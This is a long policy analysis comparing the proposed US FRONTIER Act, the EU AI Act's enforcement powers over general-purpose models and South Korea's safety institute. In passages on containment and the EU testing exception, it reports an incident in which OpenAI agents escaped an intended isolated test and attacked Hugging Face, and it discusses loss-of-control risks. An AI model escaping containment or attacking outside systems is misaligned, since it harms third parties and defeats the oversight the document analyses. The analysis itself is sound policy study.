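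The release report must describe the model's intended uses, any restrictions, the results of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outsiders took part. The developer must publish it no later than the day it deploys the model, so there is no waiting period for objections. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must send Commerce a complete copy. The report covers only risk assessments carried out under a frontier AI framework, and companies in the lowest tier need not have such a framework, so their reports could contain almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

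The registration requirement is light. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current registration statement on file, but the statement only has to name the company's owners, offices and contacts. The bill gives Commerce no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement. Failing to register carries a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. Most other breaches carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

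The annual audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the IVO's assessment judges whether the framework and the company's safety measures are good enough. A developer that promised two weak tests and ran both would pass its audit, but its IVO should object. Commerce could also rule out the weakest frameworks, because the bill requires it to set minimum standards for them within 180 days of enactment.

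### What an IVO could see

An IVO would be entitled to access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needed. The developer could impose security rules, such as confidentiality terms, if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO's report would have to describe any serious limit on its access.

The bill does not specify whether "systems" includes the weights or a copy of the model without safeguards. But its section on state laws lists model weights, training data and source code among the things that states could no longer make developers show to outside assessors. Congress could prevent a long argument at the first assessment by copying that list into the IVO's own right of access.

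The assessments would cover internal use as well as products, so they could have included the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack. But developers would not have to wait for an assessment before launching a model. An IVO would examine the company at intervals, so a developer could launch a new model the week after a report, before the IVO had assessed it.

Government testers would get no access to the models. Commerce and the Attorney General could demand the IVO's full report and supporting material, which might include test results, but if they doubted a result, they would have to ask an IVO to repeat the test.

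The system would also start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules, but no deadline for issuing the first licence. If it issued one on 1 December 2027, the very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until June 2029. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin.

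### One assessment from start to finish

Once an IVO is in place, it decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. If it delivered a report on 2 April 2029 and everyone used all the time allowed, the process would run as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 April | The IVO sends its report to the developer and Commerce at the same time |
| 16 April | The developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about the recommendations |
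| 23 April | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 2 May | The developer files its response with Commerce, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| 2 October | The IVO's next report is due |

Sending the report to both recipients at once prevents the company from openly negotiating over a draft that officials never see. The signed opinion also matters because a developer can make an inadequate plan sound impressive, and the people who found the problem must say whether the plan would solve it.

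AI can change a lot in six months, so the bill also provides for reports outside the regular cycle. If a new capability or other new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to report it. The developer then has seven days to answer, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. The report, answer and opinion must all reach Commerce within 21 days of the developer receiving the report. If the IVO concludes that a catastrophic risk is imminent, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

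### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO must decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a weapon, a serious crime by the model without human oversight, or a model escaping control.

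The test is therefore a cost-benefit calculation. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the expected harm is:

probability of the pandemic × number of deaths × value placed on each life

The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and the pandemic would kill a million people. One IVO puts the probability of the pandemic at 1 in 1,000, so the expected harm is $13 billion and the model passes. If another IVO estimates 1 in 500 from the same evidence, the expected harm is $26 billion and the model fails.

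No existing evaluation can distinguish between those two probabilities. Testers can measure how much a model helps a novice with a laboratory task, but the chance of a pandemic also depends on how many people would try to start one and how often they would fail at the other steps. The benefits are also uncertain, particularly if a rival is about to release a similar model that would provide most of them anyway.

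Even with better estimates, the definition would also fail to require some clearly worthwhile safeguards, because it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk and asks for nothing more once the model passes. In the example, a filter that cost $10 million and halved the 1-in-1,000 risk would prevent $6.5 billion in expected harm, yet the developer could leave it out. The definition would also let a more profitable model be more dangerous. A model with $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1-in-150 chance of causing the pandemic, although most of the benefits would go to the company and its customers while everyone shared the risk.

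One defence of the test is that no useful model is free of risk, so a promise of safety would be misleading. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug, but it has clinical trials that measure both in patients. An IVO would have no comparable data for an event that has never happened.

Commerce is probably the only body that could make the results consistent. Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the department would have to find every element of the plan adequate before granting a licence. It could also publish common assumptions about which disasters to consider, how to count benefits and what probabilities to start from, and order a second assessment to see whether another IVO reached the same result. A standard that is easier to apply, such as requiring every safeguard whose cost is small compared with the harm it prevents, would catch the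 missing filter.

### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

A developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies worked on similar terms and gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. An IVO that depended on three or four very rich clients would be even more reluctant to upset one.

The bill includes safeguards against some of this. An IVO would have to disclose its funding and show that it was independent of the AI industry, though it is hard to see how it could be fully independent if the industry provided most of its income. Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. This would give IVOs a good reason to report anything doubtful. Congress's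 audit office would also report on the market every year.

The bill bars developers from making an annual auditor's payment depend on the audit's result, and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. It sets no such rules for IVOs, leaving these matters to Commerce's regulations.

There is good evidence that the way auditors are paid affects how accurately they report. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment, published in 2013, with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied,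 and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act could adopt the same reforms. Developers would pay a fee to Commerce, which would assign and pay an IVO. Random assignment would work less well with only two or three IVOs, and an AI assessment involves more judgement than a pollution reading. But a developer would at least be unable to replace an assessor for being strict.

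Supporters of private assessment stress its flexibility. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill can keep up with the technology because it licenses organisations to judge each framework instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, which also welcomed the bill, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers, but it has long promoted the IVO model, so it is not a neutral judge. Competition could improve assessors' methods, but it could also reward the most lenient assessor. The outcome would depend largely on how willing Commerce was to revoke licences.

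### Between a bad report and an emergency

Suppose an IVO reports in April that a model's cyber filter is too weak. The developer replies that it will strengthen the filter next year. The IVO gives its opinion that this response is inadequate, and the developer files and publishes everything on time. The developer has then met its duties under the assessment rules, even though the model is still on sale with the weak filter.

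Commerce could order another assessment but would learn nothing new from it. The department's licensing regulations must deal with "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might let it require the repair. However, the phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and may refer only to an assessor's own failings. A developer must follow its published framework, so it would face penalties if it added the stronger filter to that document and then did not install it. But the bill does not clearly require the developer to add the filter to its framework.

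Publicity would put some pressure on the developer. A business customer or an insurer might take an adverse opinion seriously, and if the model later caused harm, the report would help victims show that the developer had known about the problem. Publicity works best for faults that outsiders can understand, and less well when the developer has redacted the relevant pages to protect its security, as the bill permits.

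Congress could close the gap by letting Commerce order a specific repair after an adverse opinion, subject to a quick appeal. Developers would object that this gives a private assessor's recommendation the force of law, but officials would still have to adopt and defend the recommendation, and the company would know exactly what it had to do.

The bill is also weak on containment. It requires a developer's framework to cover model-weight security and incident response, but sets no rule for isolating a model while the developer tests it. An IVO could criticise a poorly isolated test environment and recommend changes, but the developer could again promise to make them later. Since the Hugging Face attack began in a test, Congress could reasonably amend the bill to require secure isolation and live monitoring for tests of dangerous capabilities, with penalties that apply even without an emergency.

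### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives text gives the Commerce Secretary a much stronger power, to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power applies to developers in all three tiers. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by making a close copy.

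The Secretary can act quickly by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. If the Secretary served an order on 1 March, the developer could request a hearing until 11 March, and the Secretary would then have to decide the case by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before that date, with a written finding and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

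If the Secretary missed the April deadline, the model could return, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

Court review is the weakest part of the section. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, apparently no judge would rule on whether the evidence had justified it.

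An administration could abuse that power by suspending a company's model just as a rival launched its own. The hearing offers limited protection because the Secretary who issued the order, or an officer the Secretary chose, would conduct it. Congress would learn of the order within three days, but the bill requires only final orders to be published. Allowing the district court to hear an urgent challenge to a provisional order would remove most of the danger without preventing a fast response.

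Even so, the procedure is much better than the one Anthropic faced in June, when export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Under section 8, the government would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and, if the developer asked for a hearing, disclose the information it had relied on. These requirements cover most of what the five senators asked for after the June controls.

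Section 8 would also become the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It is less certain that this would have prevented the June controls. An administration could say it was acting on a lesser security concern, or to keep technology from foreigners, so the clause did not apply. A court would then have to decide what the real reason had been.

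Lieu has proposed a different emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, and companies would have to keep the ability to carry it out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems that operators offer to others, that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. The two bills would work better together than either would alone, because the FRONTIER Act's orders can cover internal work but the Act doesn't require developers to build a means of shutting their systems down.

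### Preemption of state laws

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, some state AI law. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing any "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

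The word "new" could cause years of litigation. California could argue that the duties in its 2025 law already exist and so survive. A developer could reply that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the June draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal ones. But the draft's ban covered state laws on how developers build models, so the office's statement does not settle what "new" means in section 9.

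The ban would also cover more developers than the federal duties that replace state law. Federal reporting would begin at 10^26 operations, but section 9 would protect anyone who builds an AI model. If a smaller model caused a serious security incident, its developer might have no federal duty to report it, and states could not impose one.

Section 9 would stop states from enacting most of a bill like Utah's HB 286, which would have made developers above the same compute threshold publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. Utah could still enact the part that protected children. A Republican wrote the bill, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

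The industry mainly argues that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

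The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. Most of those 1,134 bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the few companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations can afford to comply with several state laws. Uniform rules would save them some duplicated work. But states, rather than Congress, have acted so far, and a ban on further state laws would make everyone depend on how quickly Congress could correct its mistakes.

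Federal proposals have also repeatedly lost support because of preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They warned that technology companies would use it in court against other state measures. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

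The FRONTIER Act narrowed the freeze to three subjects but made it permanent. Only the bill's emergency orders expire. This gives developers and assessors a stable system to invest in, but Congress no longer has a deadline by which it must ask whether the system works.

On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the preemption clause. Her outline of a revised bill would make federal law a floor, so states could keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. California could still go further, but the industry would get much less of what it wanted from a federal law. Courts would also have to compare laws that differ in several ways at once. A state might, for example, require audits twice as often but accept less qualified auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law was "more protective". The revised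 bill would have to settle this, but Trahan has not yet published its text.

### CAISI's role and the state of the bills

The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs and set minimum standards. Only the Secretary could issue emergency orders, and would have to consult the Under Secretary but not follow the advice. The Under Secretary could use CAISI's staff to judge an IVO's methods, but a later Secretary could ignore the centre, even though the new office would badly need its experience of testing frontier models.

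The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, so the post would have little protection from political pressure. The bill would not clearly prevent another dismissal like the one at CAISI in April.

H.R. 9363 would secure CAISI's existence but would not give it authority over developers. Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young proposed the same idea in the 2024 version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have put CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, into law with a voluntary role. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill that July, but the full Senate never voted on it.

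| Proposal | Role for CAISI | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Permanent body overseeing developers, with $100 million a year | Published 4 June 2026, then split into separate bills |
| H.R. 9363 | Permanent body without new powers over developers, with $20 million a year | A House Science panel advanced it on 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | None stated | Introduced 23 July 2026; Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November |
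| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 version | Permanent body for voluntary testing and standards | Lapsed in January 2025 |

Like the testing bills, H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, Trahan began rewriting the bill after the elections and may advance it without Obernolte. Besides the new floor for state laws, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

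Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Democrats will control from January, so she will not need his support to get a hearing. She may need it later, because a revised bill would have to win Republican votes in the Senate. Lieu, who is writing his own bill with federal standards as a floor, has said he would reject one that treated them as a ceiling.

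## European Union: powers over general-purpose AI models already in law

The European Union already has many of the powers that British and American legislators are still debating. Its AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand documents from AI developers, examine their models, restrict sales and impose fines. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it must entrust the work to its AI Office, according to SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The office therefore both tests models and regulates their developers, a combination the Commons committee wants to avoid in Britain.

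Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Act calls a developer a "provider" and covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering a model, so that officials have a local contact.

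### Which models carry systemic risk

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, could spread widely, and has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or the harm it could do to health, security, rights or society. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change that figure as technology develops, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the US Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them.

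The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, so officials can hear about a model long before it is finished. In the earlier example, a 10^26-operation training run keeps 10,000 chips busy for nearly ten months. If it started on 1 March 2027, it would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations on 29 March and finish in mid-December. The developer would know from the start that the model would cross the threshold, so it would have to notify the Commission by about 15 March, nine months before training ended. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It does not have to include safety results, which may not exist yet.

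A provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. For example, a training run that went badly might use 2 × 10^25 operations and produce a model no better than much smaller ones. The provider has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps the label. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, test results and the number of users in the EU. This power partly solves the problem of small models that better training methods have made dangerous, but officials must first notice them.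 A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, though it may have replaced the model by then.

### Duties on developers

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Some open-source models are exempt from part of the documentation, unless they carry systemic risk (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

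The further duties for systemic-risk models appear in the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 55*, which the non-profit publishes as part of its online guide to the Act. The provider must:

- test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
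- protect the model and the hardware that runs it from cyberattack.

The developer does this testing itself, and the Act does not define how much risk is too much.

### The Code of Practice and the model report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

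A signatory first writes a framework for assessing and limiting risk. It must then examine each model for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It compares the results with risk levels it set in advance and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards or withhold the model. The Commission influences this decision indirectly, because the signatory both sets the risk levels and judges whether the model meets them.

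The model report records that decision for the AI Office. It describes the model and its behaviour, and explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let officials see some of the behaviour behind a score, although five examples from a test with thousands of questions will rarely reveal an unusual failure. The developer must include outside evaluators' reports or justify not having any. For its most capable models, it must update the model report at least every six months. The model report closely resembles a safety case, but the model can go on sale without the AI Office accepting it.

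Arab 48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code. Amazon also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

Signing the Code makes it easier to prove compliance. Under Article 55, developers may rely on the Code to show that they meet their safety duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard that supports the law. Developers that do not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta, which has not signed, has the same legal duties as OpenAI but must design its own way of meeting them.

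The Commission must also consider a signatory's commitments when it sets a fine. The AI Office has promised to help providers, especially signatories, comply, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and model access, because it would know less about what they were doing.

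Despite these advantages, the Commission can investigate a signatory, test its model and fine it. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a developer has complied.

### Requests for information

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can begin by requesting the documentation that providers must already keep and any other information necessary to assess whether they comply, even if it does not suspect a breach. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its work.

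Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. A provider's lawyers can respond on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any false or missing information.

### Evaluations

Testing the model requires more justification. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but has no veto. The office can then evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance, if the information it already has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It does not have to ask for documents before a systemic-risk evaluation, which could save weeks in an emergency.

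Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an API, which lets testers' software query the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, letting the Commission demand access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Testers can get every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must also remove any constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. Those constraints should include safeguards that hide what the model can do, but the regulation does not mention them, so a provider might dispute this.

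The Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did. ControlAI's draft bill contains a similar rule. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the US Energy Department access comparable to what EU law already provides.

The provider has some protection, since the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and the Commission must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline in a formal decision. The provider can also ask for more time and object to an outside expert it considers biased or unqualified.

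### Corrective measures and emergency bans

Under Article 93, the European Commission can request changes from a provider where necessary and appropriate. The Commission can ask the provider to meet its basic duties, such as documentation, or to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask for new safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

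EU law gives officials a clearer way than the FRONTIER Act does to act after a bad report but before an emergency. If the AI Office found that a cyber filter was too weak, the Commission could request a stronger one. The developer could also offer to make the change during a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make that commitment binding and close the matter.

The Commission's power to request compliance covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54 but not the safety and security duties in Article 55. If a developer protected its model's weights badly, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could request a specific repair. Its other options would be to seek to restrict sales or begin proceedings for a fine, which are much heavier responses to a fault that might take a week to fix.

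In urgent cases the implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It must find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the law. The Commission therefore could not use this power against even a very dangerous model if its provider had complied with every duty. The regulation sets no maximum length for such a ban, whereas the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would lapse after 45 days.

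A developer could also challenge the ban's legal basis. An implementing regulation is secondary legislation meant to settle details, and the AI Act authorised this one to set out arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. The developer could argue that a sales ban is too important to count as one of those arrangements. The Act's list of grounds for a fine does not mention interim measures, so to fine a company that defied a ban, the Commission might have to show that the company had also broken the Act itself.

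### Fines and the right to a defence

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, about 11 days' revenue. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act, withheld or misrepresented information, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation.

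The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages of at least 12-point type, excluding annexes of evidence. It can also see the documents behind the findings, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read them in full if they promise not to share them with the company. This helps the company defend itself without giving it a competitor's secrets. The right to see the documents begins only after the preliminary findings, so a developer fighting an interim ban would not yet have it.

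Article 94 also gives providers a general right to be heard before the Commission takes a measure against them, normally with at least ten working days to respond. The Commission can act sooner in an emergency. Providers can challenge binding decisions in the EU courts, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

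### Can the AI Office test a model before release?

When the enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The Act does not clearly grant this power, and it does not require the Commission to test or approve a model first. A provider that has notified the Commission can launch its model without waiting for a reply.

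Signatories to the Code send the AI Office more material than the Act alone requires, but some of it may arrive after the launch:

| What the AI Office receives | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | Every provider whose model meets the threshold | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will |
| Safety and security framework | Code signatories | Within five business days of confirming it, which they must do at least two weeks before release |
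| Model report | Code signatories | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts that they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report |
| Technical documentation | Every provider | On request |

The office may lack the power to insist on testing an unreleased model, because the Act's definition of a "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On that reading, a developer could refuse to let officials test a prototype.

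The Commission could reasonably reply that the duty to notify can arise months before release, which would be strange if the Act did not cover models before release. According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. The law firm Freshfields notes that the duties to assess risks and provide cybersecurity apply throughout that lifecycle. Article 55 also refers to risks from development.

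The interim powers support the Commission's case less than they seem to. The regulation refers to preventing a model from being "made available" on the market, but in EU law that phrase covers later sales as well as the first, so it could mean stopping sales of a model that is already out. The Commission's case looks strongest for a finished model days from its European launch, and much weaker for one still in training.

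The AI Office may get early access without winning this argument. Since August 2025, the European Commission has expected providers to collaborate informally with its technical staff. A developer that plans to sell in Europe knows that the office can demand its weights soon after launch, so it has good reason to discuss problems beforehand. Such access is still voluntary, but it is backed by more legal pressure than AISI can apply.

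The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a company's internal use of an unreleased model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that ran the checks inside a public chatbot would probably count, but one that only helped engineers build the next model might not.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) describes whether the Act applies to internal models as an open question and examines exceptions for scientific research and for testing before release. It notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. The Code counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but a developer would probably first use that ability internally, where the Commission's powers are least certain.

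The Hugging Face attack shows how the exception for testing could be disputed. The exception does not cover tests in "real world conditions", and OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. But OpenAI had intended an isolated test, so it could argue that an accidental escape did not make the test a real-world one. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this dispute by expressly covering internal use.

### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

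The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler may have seen the requests himself, since his firm represents providers in the EU, but both dates could be right if the office sent the requests in batches.

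Mondaq describes two sets of questions, one about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Arab 48 reports that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and if it is right, most of the companies may have received questions about copyright and training data rather than catastrophic risk.

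The Commission has not named the recipients, but Arab 48 reports that they included Chinese companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that the office had contacted developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler reports that companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about their Article 55 duties.

Article 91 obliges providers of general-purpose models to reply to requests for information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The requests' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a recipient, because under the Act's separate rules for AI systems a company can decline to answer a simple request, though it must not give a false answer.

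No evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026, though the AI Office could have begun an evaluation without announcing it. A fine by then would have been surprisingly quick, given the time the Commission needs to review the replies, prepare its findings and hear the company's defence.

The office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers, and companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report its developer for breaking the rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may notice a change in the model's behaviour before officials do, though some will hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

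### Staff and outside evaluators

The AI Office has stronger powers than AISI but probably less capacity to test models. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff. Many of them work on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the Act, while AISI's technical staff work mainly on testing and research. The Commission's 2025 tender for outside help in assessing general-purpose models was worth about €9 million, much less than AISI's annual budget.

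The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can warn the office about a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint its members to carry out evaluations. But most panel members have other jobs, and a thorough test of an AI agent can take a team of engineers several weeks.

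The Commission can also hire outside evaluators from a standing list or through a tender. Before appointing one, it must consider any contracts the evaluator has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an evaluator. Many of the best evaluators gained their experience by testing models for developers, so applying the rule too strictly would leave the Commission with evaluators who are independent but have never worked with a frontier model.

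The EU's design is better than the FRONTIER Act's on this point because the Commission, not the developer, picks the evaluator for an official test. Outside evaluations under the Code are less independent because the developer chooses the evaluator. The developer can also skip an outside evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. Until the AI Office regularly tests models itself, it will depend heavily on evidence that developers have produced or commissioned.

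## South Korea, Japan and China: three other legal arrangements

The EU gives testing and enforcement to the same office. In South Korea, Japan and China, the institute's legal basis is largely separate from the state's power to compel developers. South Korea provides for its institute in statute but leaves enforcement to a minister. Japan's AI law does not mention the country's institute and gives nobody the power to compel a developer. China requires checks before launch, and its internet regulator oversees them without needing a safety institute.

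### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI safety institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, to deal with risks that include misuse and loss of control (Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*). Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" (Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*). The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which provides for the institute, a month after it opened (Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

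The act keeps the division that Kim described. The English contents list from KLRI (2026), the state's legislation research institute, lists the safety institute under Article 12, in a chapter on promoting AI, and investigations under Article 40. As enacted, Article 12 allows the science minister to operate a safety institute but does not require the minister to do so. It therefore gives the institute a recognised purpose but only weak protection against a minister who wants to close it. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes that purpose as research, risk analysis and cooperation.

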